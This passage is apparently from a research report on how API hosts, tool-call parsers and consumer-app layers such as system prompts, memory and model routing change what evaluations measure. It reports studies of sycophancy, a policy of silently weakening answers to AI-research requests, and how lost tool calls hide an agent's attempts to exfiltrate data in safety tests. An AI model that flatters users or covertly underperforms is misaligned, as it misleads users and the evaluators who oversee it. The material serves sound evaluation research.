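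Other calls fail because of what the model wrote. NVIDIA's *Build Tool-Calling Parsers in Rust with AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the model stops halfway through the name of a city, so there is no complete call to parse. In the other, it writes a well-formed call to a tool that the script never offered. NVIDIA advises passing on the second call unchanged and letting the serving software check it, because correcting the tool's name would hide what the model wrote.

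### The first verifier

Moonshot released its verifier in 2025 after many complaints about K2's tool calls. The company had seen large differences between hosts and feared that customers choosing a host for speed and price would overlook them. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in the results, but anyone can rerun the half of the test requests that it has published.

The verifier sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. Half of the requests are public, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, describes them. Each contains a conversation and a list of tools, and the prompts average about 4,300 characters. In one example, the user is discussing screenshots of an AI-generated picture, and the model can search the web or open a page. Moonshot's endpoint answered without using either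 tool.

*Trigger similarity* measures whether the host's endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Let $TP$ be the number of requests on which both endpoints call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host's does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's does. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

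Trigger similarity is the $F_1$ score. For K2 0905 on vLLM, the published percentages imply that vLLM and Moonshot both called a tool on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on about 239 and Moonshot alone on about 188. Precision is therefore 82.0%, recall 85.2% and $F_1$ 83.6%.

That is a good result, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% when the company repeated the test on it, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80% for this model. It accepts scores above 73% for K2 Thinking, whose repeats averaged 76%. The measure ignores which tool the model calls, so two endpoints can match on a request while calling different tools.

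*Schema accuracy* is the share of responses with tool calls whose calls fit the schema. The table shows results from 15 November 2025 for selected hosts and the two open-source engines. "Pass" means trigger similarity reached Moonshot's threshold.

| Endpoint | K2 0905, trigger similarity | K2 0905, schema accuracy | K2 Thinking, trigger similarity | K2 Thinking, schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
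| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | Pass | 99.8% | Pass | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | Pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | Pass | 72.4% | Pass | 95.7% |
| Together | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | – | – |
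| vLLM | Pass | 76.0% | Pass | 87.2% |
| SGLang | Pass | 73.1% | Pass | 95.5% |

A host can have a low trigger similarity because it returns too many tool calls or too few. Nebius returned tool calls on 644 requests with K2 0905, about half of Moonshot's 1,274. Chutes returned them on 3,657 requests with K2 Thinking, compared with Moonshot's 1,958. A researcher who saw only the Nebius and Chutes results might have concluded that K2 0905 was reluctant to use tools and that K2 Thinking was far too eager.

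Four hosts, AtlasCloud, Baseten, Together and Volc, had almost the same schema accuracy on K2 0905 as SGLang. Hosts often build their services on SGLang or vLLM, so a shared weakness in those engines could explain these scores.

### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

An engineer writing for vLLM used the verifier to find out why K2 0905 worked much worse on vLLM than on Moonshot's API. The first run, on vLLM 0.11.0, produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engineer found three faults.

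The first problem was a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn. vLLM has to pass the template a setting that adds this marker, but for security reasons it passes only settings that the template function declares. Kimi's function accepted the setting without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The model then often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. To locate the fault, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished string to a lower-level endpoint, which removed most of the failures. The Kimi team then declared the setting in the model's files.

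A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message with a tool call often has no other text, so its content is an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string into a list with one empty item, and the template inserted that list into the prompt as literal text, including the brackets. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

The third fault was the strict parser that discarded "search:2". The model sometimes wrote such identifiers because it copied them from earlier messages, which could come from a system that used a different format. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming all earlier identifiers before the model sees them. The Kimi team recommended that hosts do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the first two faults had already made the wrong identifiers less common.

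vLLM gives counts only from before the first repair and after the last, so the effect of each repair is unknown.

| Result on vLLM | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a tool call | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 87.9% | 76.0% |

(The text of vLLM's report gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls after the repairs, but the figures in its table match Moonshot's.)

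Schema accuracy fell even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. The measure leaves out calls that the model never wrote or the parser never found, so a badly broken endpoint can still score well. Trigger similarity reveals the problem, since it could not have been higher than about 33% before the repairs, when only 248 responses contained tool calls.

### Constrained decoding

After the repairs, K2 on vLLM still sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses *constrained decoding*. At each step, the engine works out the set $A$ of tokens that could continue a valid call and excludes all others. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability is

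$$p'_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A}p_j} & \text{if } i\in A,\\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Moonshot's 100% schema accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model never invents a tool. A researcher studying that tendency through Moonshot's API would get a misleading result, because the Enforcer hides it.

Constrained decoding has since become easier to get. Ubicloud, a host, maintained its own version of vLLM to get fully valid calls from Kimi and DeepSeek models, according to its article *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*. vLLM 0.31 then added support for constrained decoding, which Ubicloud says gives 100% schema accuracy on the newer models in both families.

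The feature isn't always active, however. *Structural Tag*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software, lists the parsers that support this kind of constraint. With any other parser, the server accepts the request but doesn't guarantee the format, so a successful response doesn't show whether the server enforced it.

A constraint can also cause failures if it doesn't match the parser or the model. According to a vLLM pull request, when a script required Kimi K2 or K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM could force the model to write the call in a generic format that the Kimi parser might miss. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* warns that enforcing a fixed order of fields breaks models that write valid arguments in a different order.

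Tang and Zheng found another drawback in small models. When they forced nine models to make a single tool call, every model produced a valid one in all eight trials. But when they required a call on every turn of a longer task, the weaker models could never stop. One reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run.

### The second verifier

In April 2026, Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which tests more than tool calls, together with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported strange benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Many had used the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its API enforce the right ones in thinking mode and check that scripts returned the model's earlier reasoning. Moonshot then found a large gap between its own API and another company's on the benchmark LiveBench, and further tests showed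 that such gaps were widespread.

The new verifier has six checks:

| Check | Purpose | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Confirm that the API enforces limits on settings such as temperature | – |
| OCRBench | Find image-processing faults in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Test the preparation of varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Use long answers to reveal cache faults and damage from quantization | 98.4 |
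| Tool calls | Measure trigger similarity and schema accuracy, as before | – |
| SWE-Bench | Test a full programming agent | – |

A host must pass the parameter check before the benchmarks begin. Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate sandbox. The full evaluation took about 15 hours when run one test at a time on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it's more practical for a host than for a researcher who wants a quick check before an experiment.

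Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and a third engine, KTransformers, to fix faults at their source. It promised a public leaderboard of hosts but published no hosts' scores when it announced the verifier.

### Exacto

OpenRouter responded in October 2025 by introducing Exacto, an option that sends requests only to hosts with a good record on tool calls. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) describes three checks that OpenRouter applies to every tool call it handles: whether the arguments are valid JSON (a standard data format), whether the script offered the named tool, and whether the arguments fit that tool's schema. To qualify for Exacto, a host had to rank among the best on these checks, call tools about as often as other hosts did, and not have been blocked often by customers.

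Exacto initially covered five models, including Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenRouter, it raised scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 10–20% compared with default routing. In March 2026, OpenRouter made an automatic version the default for requests with tools and reported the first results:

- For GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, the share of requests with a faulty tool call fell from about 8% to about 1%.
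- For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%.
- For DeepSeek V3.2, it fell by 16%, and the model's score on airline tasks rose from 69% to 74%.

These figures compare only a few days of traffic before and after the change, so a change in customers' requests could explain some of the improvement. But an improvement is plausible, because the new routing tries the hosts with the most errors last, which also gives hosts a commercial reason to fix their faults.

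OpenRouter attributes these errors to tool-call parsers more often than to quantization, and has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool-call quality. In the vLLM case, however, two of the three faults were in the prompt, not the parser.

Like schema accuracy, OpenRouter's error rate can look good even when a host's parser loses many tool calls. According to OpenRouter's current documentation, the rate covers only requests on which the model finished with a recognized tool call. OpenRouter does look for missed calls, but only at the start of the answer, and it doesn't count them as errors. The airline benchmark is more likely to reveal that a host is losing calls.

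The automatic version can also move an agent to a different host in the middle of a conversation, so different calls in the same transcript may have gone through different parsers.

### Requests that never reached the model

Tool calls can also fail before the request reaches the model. Tang and Zheng ran nine small models through Ollama on a programming task that needs several tool calls, with eight runs per model. Ollama checks whether a model's template supports tools before running the model. The templates for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 didn't, so Ollama rejected every request for those two models with an error.

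The test program tried again, gave up and saved a message such as "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as if the model had written it, without recording the type of error. A simple count of tool calls in the log would therefore give both models a score of 0%, although neither had processed any tokens.

Tang and Zheng then sent the same kind of request to other engines in their default configurations.

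| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Call as text | Call as text | Rejected | Call as text |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | Text | Rejected | Text |
| Gemma-3-270m | Rejected | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

The llama.cpp test used the same weight files as Ollama, so the weights can't be the cause of the rejections. vLLM rejects all such requests until the operator turns on tool calls and chooses a parser. When Tang and Zheng did so, vLLM accepted the requests but still returned no structured calls. The Qwen model wrote its call in a code block that the chosen parser didn't recognize, and Phi-3 wrote ordinary prose.

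A control experiment tested whether the models that Ollama accepted did badly because of the request format or because the prompt gave them too little guidance. In the first condition, the script sent the tools only in the usual structured field. In the second, it also listed the tools and the call format in the prompt. In the third, it gave this information only in the prompt. The table shows the average share of a model's turns that contained a valid call.

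| Model | Structured field | Field and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini | Rejected | – | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Rejected | – | 100% |

Adding text to the prompt helped every accepted model, so missing guidance caused much of the shortfall. Llama did worse with text alone, probably because its developer had trained it to use a structured format. Giving every model the same text format may therefore put some at a disadvantage. Gemma-3-4B's 100% also overstates its performance, because the rate excludes the half of its turns on which it gave no response.

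These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Phi-3's 38% runs from 12% to 75%. The averaging method also affects the scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 34% with text only when Tang and Zheng weighted each run equally, but 85% when they pooled all turns, because one run repeated valid calls for 41 turns while the other seven failed almost at once. They therefore make no claims about which models or sizes are better at tool use.

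The rejections are much firmer evidence, because they don't depend on sampling and recurred on two other tasks. Tang and Zheng tested only Ollama 0.30.8, so the rejections may not occur in other versions. They tested vLLM and SGLang with just two models and didn't test commercial hosts. The logging fault was in one test program, and programs that save errors separately would avoid it.

### Effects on agent safety tests

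Some safety tests give an agent a tool it could misuse and count how often it does so. If the serving stack loses tool calls, the agent will look safer than it is. Suppose a model would try to send confidential data to an outsider in 30 of 100 runs, but only 17% of its calls get through, which is roughly K2's rate on vLLM before the repairs. The log would show about five attempts.

Smaller losses also matter if an agent needs several successful steps before it can do anything harmful. If $h$ is the share of runs in which the model would take the harmful action, $r$ the chance that any one call works and $k$ the number of calls needed, the test will record a rate of about

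$$h\times r^{k}.$$

With $r=0.95$ and $k=10$, this is 60% of the true rate. The real loss may be smaller, because an agent can often retry after an error.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, making a model look more willing to act than it is. This could happen when an endpoint calls tools too often, as Chutes did with K2 Thinking, or when constrained decoding requires a call on every turn, so the model cannot refuse in words.

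Existing scoring rules don't always separate model errors from faults in the serving stack. *ToolFailBench* (2026) labels a response "Tool-Skip" if the task needs a tool and the model produces no valid call that runs. A call that the parser lost would get the same label as a decision not to use the tool. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) excludes runs that fail because of infrastructure, but it counts invalid tool calls as the agent's own failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also treats malformed calls as misuse by the agent. These rules are reasonable for judging a whole deployed system, but they can count a template or parser fault against the model.

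Fireworks AI also warns that an overloaded system can report success without showing that it has hit a rate limit, which may look like a problem with the model.

When a model appears never to call a tool, Tang and Zheng recommend first checking whether the server rejected the request or returned nothing, and then whether the server has a suitable parser. A researcher should attribute the missing calls to the model only if neither check finds a fault.

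## What does a consumer app add to a closed model?

A consumer app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini adds instructions, stored facts about the user and search results to the user's question, and may also choose which model answers. A plain API request leaves out most of this. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that seven closed systems scored on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the app, and it lists nine layers where the two can differ. The table is adapted from that list and covers the layers that developers or users can describe.

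| Layer | Consumer app | Plain API request |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Subscription plan, feature switches and hidden trials can affect the answer | The request names a model |
| Developer's instructions | Long system prompt, partly or wholly hidden | Little or nothing |
| User's context | Custom instructions, memory and past chats | Only what the request contains |
| Reasoning and sampling | Developer's defaults, with a menu for some settings | Parameters the researcher can set |
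| Tools | Search and other tools may start automatically | None unless the researcher adds them |
| Safety checks | A flagged request may go to another model | A flagged request usually gets a refusal |
| Display | Formatting, citations and interactive elements | Raw text or data |

Outsiders can't observe two of the remaining layers, the serving software and the weights, so they can't confirm that an app and an API run the same weights under one model name.

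### System prompts

Anthropic publishes some of the instructions its apps send to the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. Some chats with web search off use that version, while all others, including every chat with web search on, use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API.

The published system prompts can affect behaviour that researchers measure. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under the newer prompt, Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, even if the user rewords the request later in the conversation after Claude has declined. Claude must also give brief answers with short caveats, and must not advise on doses of illegal drugs.

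A system prompt can also supply facts. The app's prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls. The events came after the model's training cutoff, and according to the prompt, Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Someone who asked about them through the API, without the notice or a search tool, would probably get a worse answer.

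Willison also asked Fable 5.1 how it decides to end an abusive conversation, a topic the published prompt no longer covers. Its reply listed detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the app adds for features such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

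Neumann, Zafar and colleagues note in *Position is Power* (2025) that OpenAI publishes general rules on how its models should rank instructions from different sources. These rules are not the text of ChatGPT's system prompt. Wang, Baumann and colleagues approximated the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with publicly circulating texts, which they warn may be incomplete or out of date.

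Most leaked prompts are hard to verify. Users often obtain them by asking the model, which may paraphrase, leave things out or make things up. Some prompts also tell the model to keep its instructions secret. Even an accurate leak shows only what one account received on one date with certain features switched on. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) draws on a public collection of leaked prompts. A reader could check the core of that text against Anthropic's version, but the tool instructions have no official version.

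### Does it matter where the prompt mentions the user?

An app that stores facts about a user has to put them somewhere in the model's input. Neumann and colleagues tested whether the position matters, using six models through their APIs at temperature zero. In one condition, the system prompt said the model was talking to, for example, a Christian. In the other, the user's message said "I am a Christian". The model then wrote 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups, and the researchers repeated this with each group as the user's stated identity.

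A classifier scored how negative each description was. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to audience $i$, the bias for that group is

$$B_j=\max_i s_{ij}-\min_i s_{ij}.$$

$B_j$ is zero if the audience makes no difference. The table shows the average $B_j$ with the audience in the system prompt, minus the average with the audience in the user's message.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
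|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

For five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named it than when the user's message did. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help preserve economic inequality, but it described centrists neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

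The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the effect, perhaps much of it, could come from that instruction rather than from the position of the information. The same problem affects a second experiment, in which the models ranked four cases by priority in scenarios such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, naming the audience in the system prompt changed the rankings more than naming it in the user's message. All six models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

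### Memory and past chats

An app's default memory setting can depend on the user's subscription. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, Claude's memory starts switched on for anyone with a Free, Pro or Max plan, but Team and Enterprise organizations have to turn it on themselves. Claude keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of memory unless the user allows them.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared real accounts with plain API requests. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in, paste 13 prompts into the app and copy back the answers. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the APIs, at a temperature of 1. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers and 35% of answers from users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%.

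On one medical question from the MMLU knowledge test, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, but the API did not. The researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so this doesn't show how often a typical question would be affected. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the users' accounts had the app's system prompt and other layers too, and the researchers didn't compare them with a fresh app session.

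A follow-up through the API came closer to isolating the effect of personal context. Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated ten users with past conversations and ten with user profiles, and placed that context before each of 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated plain runs, which had no added context. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score was lower than that of any plain run. On 23% of questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the simulated past conversations that it never gave in ten plain runs. Another ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers, so 23% is an upper limit on what personal context added.

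*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how real conversations affect a model's later answers. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without these conversations as context, and used a judge model to check whether the answers were overly agreeable.

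A short memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although giving Llama the user's full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Invented conversations with no information about the user also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini, so some of the increase comes from having any earlier conversation.

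Models reflected a user's political views more closely only when they could infer them. In those cases, participants rated how well an explanation matched their views about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale.

*OP-Bench* (2026) also reports more deferential language with memory switched on, and stronger effects with more sophisticated memory systems. However, its prompt for the memory condition told the model to act as the user's friend, which could itself encourage agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a helpful control, giving the model either the right user's profile or a very different person's. If both profiles make the model more agreeable, the cause is the presence of a profile, not the facts in it.

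### Tools and reasoning effort

Web search can let a model look up answers in a test meant to measure what it already knows. Wang, Baumann and colleagues switched off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but they couldn't switch off web search in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to search. That instruction made Gemini's prompt slightly different from the one they wanted to test.

The apps also set how long a model reasons, often through a menu with its own names. Wang, Baumann and colleagues matched "Fast" and "Thinking" in the Gemini app to one API model, Gemini 3 Flash, at its low and high thinking levels. In ChatGPT, the available levels depend on the plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Medium and High for Plus users, and Extra High only for more expensive plans. Business users can also let ChatGPT add reasoning automatically when they have chosen Instant.

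ChatGPT can now also mix text with visuals and interactive elements. Users can reduce these but can't guarantee a text-only response, so a script that extracts answers from the page may miss part of a response.

### Which model answers?

One name in an app's menu can cover several models. In ChatGPT, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at levels from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. "Latest" means GPT-6.2 for users with the newest menu and GPT-6 for others. When someone on the $200 plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. A long test could therefore start with one model and finish with another.

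An app may also choose a model based on the question. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT had begun sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It made this choice separately for each message, and users could ask which model was active. ChatGPT also had an Auto mode that sent harder questions to a reasoning model. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had made this mode optional after many users found the routing opaque.

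When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that its safety classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be informed. That average is a poor guide to studies of dangerous capabilities, which concentrate on the topics that trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity tasks.

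Users didn't initially get a notice for every safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a policy of making Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested the model's AI research skills before the change may have recorded deliberately weakened answers with nothing in the transcript to show it.

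The apps and the API now handle flagged requests differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

| | Claude apps | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Default response to a flagged request | Another model answers | Refusal |
| What the user or client learns | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | The reason for stopping and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio" |
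| Choice | Users can turn switching off, so that the conversation pauses | Clients can turn fallback on |
| Later messages | Stay with the substitute until the user switches back | Go to the requested model, unless the client has turned fallback on |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Two users could therefore ask the same harmless question and get answers from different models because of something in one user's memory.

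Fallback also varies between Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 doesn't pass biology questions to another model, but Opus 5.5 passes some of them to Opus 5. Both models refuse outright to repeat their internal reasoning word for word. Anthropic's guidance for API clients warns that asking a model to fill in a scratchpad before answering can trigger this refusal. Safety researchers often use such scratchpads, so newer models may refuse a prompt that worked on an older one.

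If a classifier stops an answer partway through and the API client has turned on fallback, a second model takes over. With streaming, which delivers text as the model writes it, the second model continues from the partial answer, so the final answer comes from both models. Without streaming, the second model starts again and writes the whole answer.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic blamed a month of complaints about Claude's quality on three changes, including the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning. The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

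| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly cleared earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could still choose high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

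The new system prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to find. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions.

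Claude Code test results that spring could depend on the date of the test. On 1 April, Opus 4.6 ran with lower default effort and could lose its earlier reasoning. On 12 April, neither problem remained and the new prompt had not yet arrived, so repeating the test could have shown an improvement under the same model name. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the prompt change, so comparing it at launch with Opus 4.6 a few days earlier would have mixed the effects of a new model and a new prompt. Researchers who used the Agent SDK faced the same risk, even though they ran Claude from their own scripts and might have called this API access.

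## Do results measured through an API hold in the consumer app?

API results only partly carry over to the consumer app. Benchmark scores are usually a few points lower in the app. Safety-related behaviour, such as flattering users or encouraging their delusions, can differ far more, and whether the app or the API does better depends on the model and the test. All the direct comparisons so far are limited because the app and the API may not run the same weights.

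### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

In the largest comparison, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. Six of the nine benchmarks cover general abilities, and the other three cover social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. A program typed each prompt into the app through a browser rather than pasting it, because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment. The program sent the same prompt to the API within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall between the two. The researchers switched off memory and chat history, ran every test five times and scored both sets of answers with the same software.

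All seven systems scored lower in the app, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The average gap of 3.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. It varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | API score minus app score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a scene) | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.9 |
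| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.5 | 2.3 to 4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | 3.9 | 2.5 to 5.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | 5.3 | 4.0 to 6.7 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | 11.9 | 9.6 to 14.2 |

Without the sycophancy test, the average gap on the other eight is about 2.4 points.

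The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In each of 100 original posts, the forum's readers sided with the poster. A second version of each post reverses the roles, so that the poster is now in the wrong. A model that defends the poster both times is simply agreeing with the person asking, and the score is

$$1-\frac{\text{pairs in which the model defends both posters}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

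Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app, a gap of 28.4 points, the largest in the study. That means it defended both posters in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app.

The next-largest gap is less certain. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in the app, but the gap has a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. Some app runs must have scored much lower than others, so a temporary fault may have contributed.

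Wang and colleagues conclude that moving from the API to the app can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 Thinking's average gap of 5.0 points exceeds the 4.5-point difference between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant through the API. However, the 4.5-point figure counts gains and losses alike. The newer Instant model beat the older one on only one of the nine benchmarks, and its average was 1.3 points lower. The app gap is therefore about as large as a typical difference between two versions, but this pair doesn't show how much performance drops when going back a version.

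Rankings also changed. A rank correlation of 1 means that the seven systems finish in the same order in the API and the app, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was 0.96 for TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience but only 0.07 for GSM8K and 0.11 for MMLU. Low correlations are less concerning when scores are close. On MMLU, the API scores of all seven systems lay within 3.4 points of one another, so only three or four of the 96 questions separated first place from last. Some reversals were larger. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the app.

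The app's answers also varied more between runs than the API's. For each question, the researchers measured the percentage of pairs of runs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. A question answered correctly in four of five runs, for example, scores 60%, because six of the ten pairs agree. The average score was 96.9% for the API and 94.8% for the app.

### Does the system prompt explain the gap?

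The app's hidden system prompt is an obvious suspect. For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues put a publicly circulating version of that prompt in front of their API requests. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. But the average size of the accuracy gap, regardless of direction, barely moved, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (The published gaps for the individual tests average 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the researchers must have calculated their figures differently. Neither pair of figures shows a clear improvement.)

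The average hides large movements in both directions. With plus and minus signs kept, the app's deficit shrinks from 3.4 points to about 0.5 once the API has a system prompt. On some tests, though, the prompt pushed the API score well past the app's, and on others it pushed the score the wrong way. The sycophancy test has some of the clearest examples:

| System | API | API with approximate system prompt | App |
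|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

Adding the leaked system prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's API score close to its app score. Claude Opus 4.6 was more sycophantic in the app than through the API, but adding the leaked prompt to the API test made it less sycophantic. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding a leaked prompt will bring API results closer to what users see. The leaked prompts may be out of date, so this experiment doesn't rule out the real prompts as the cause of the difference between the app and the API.

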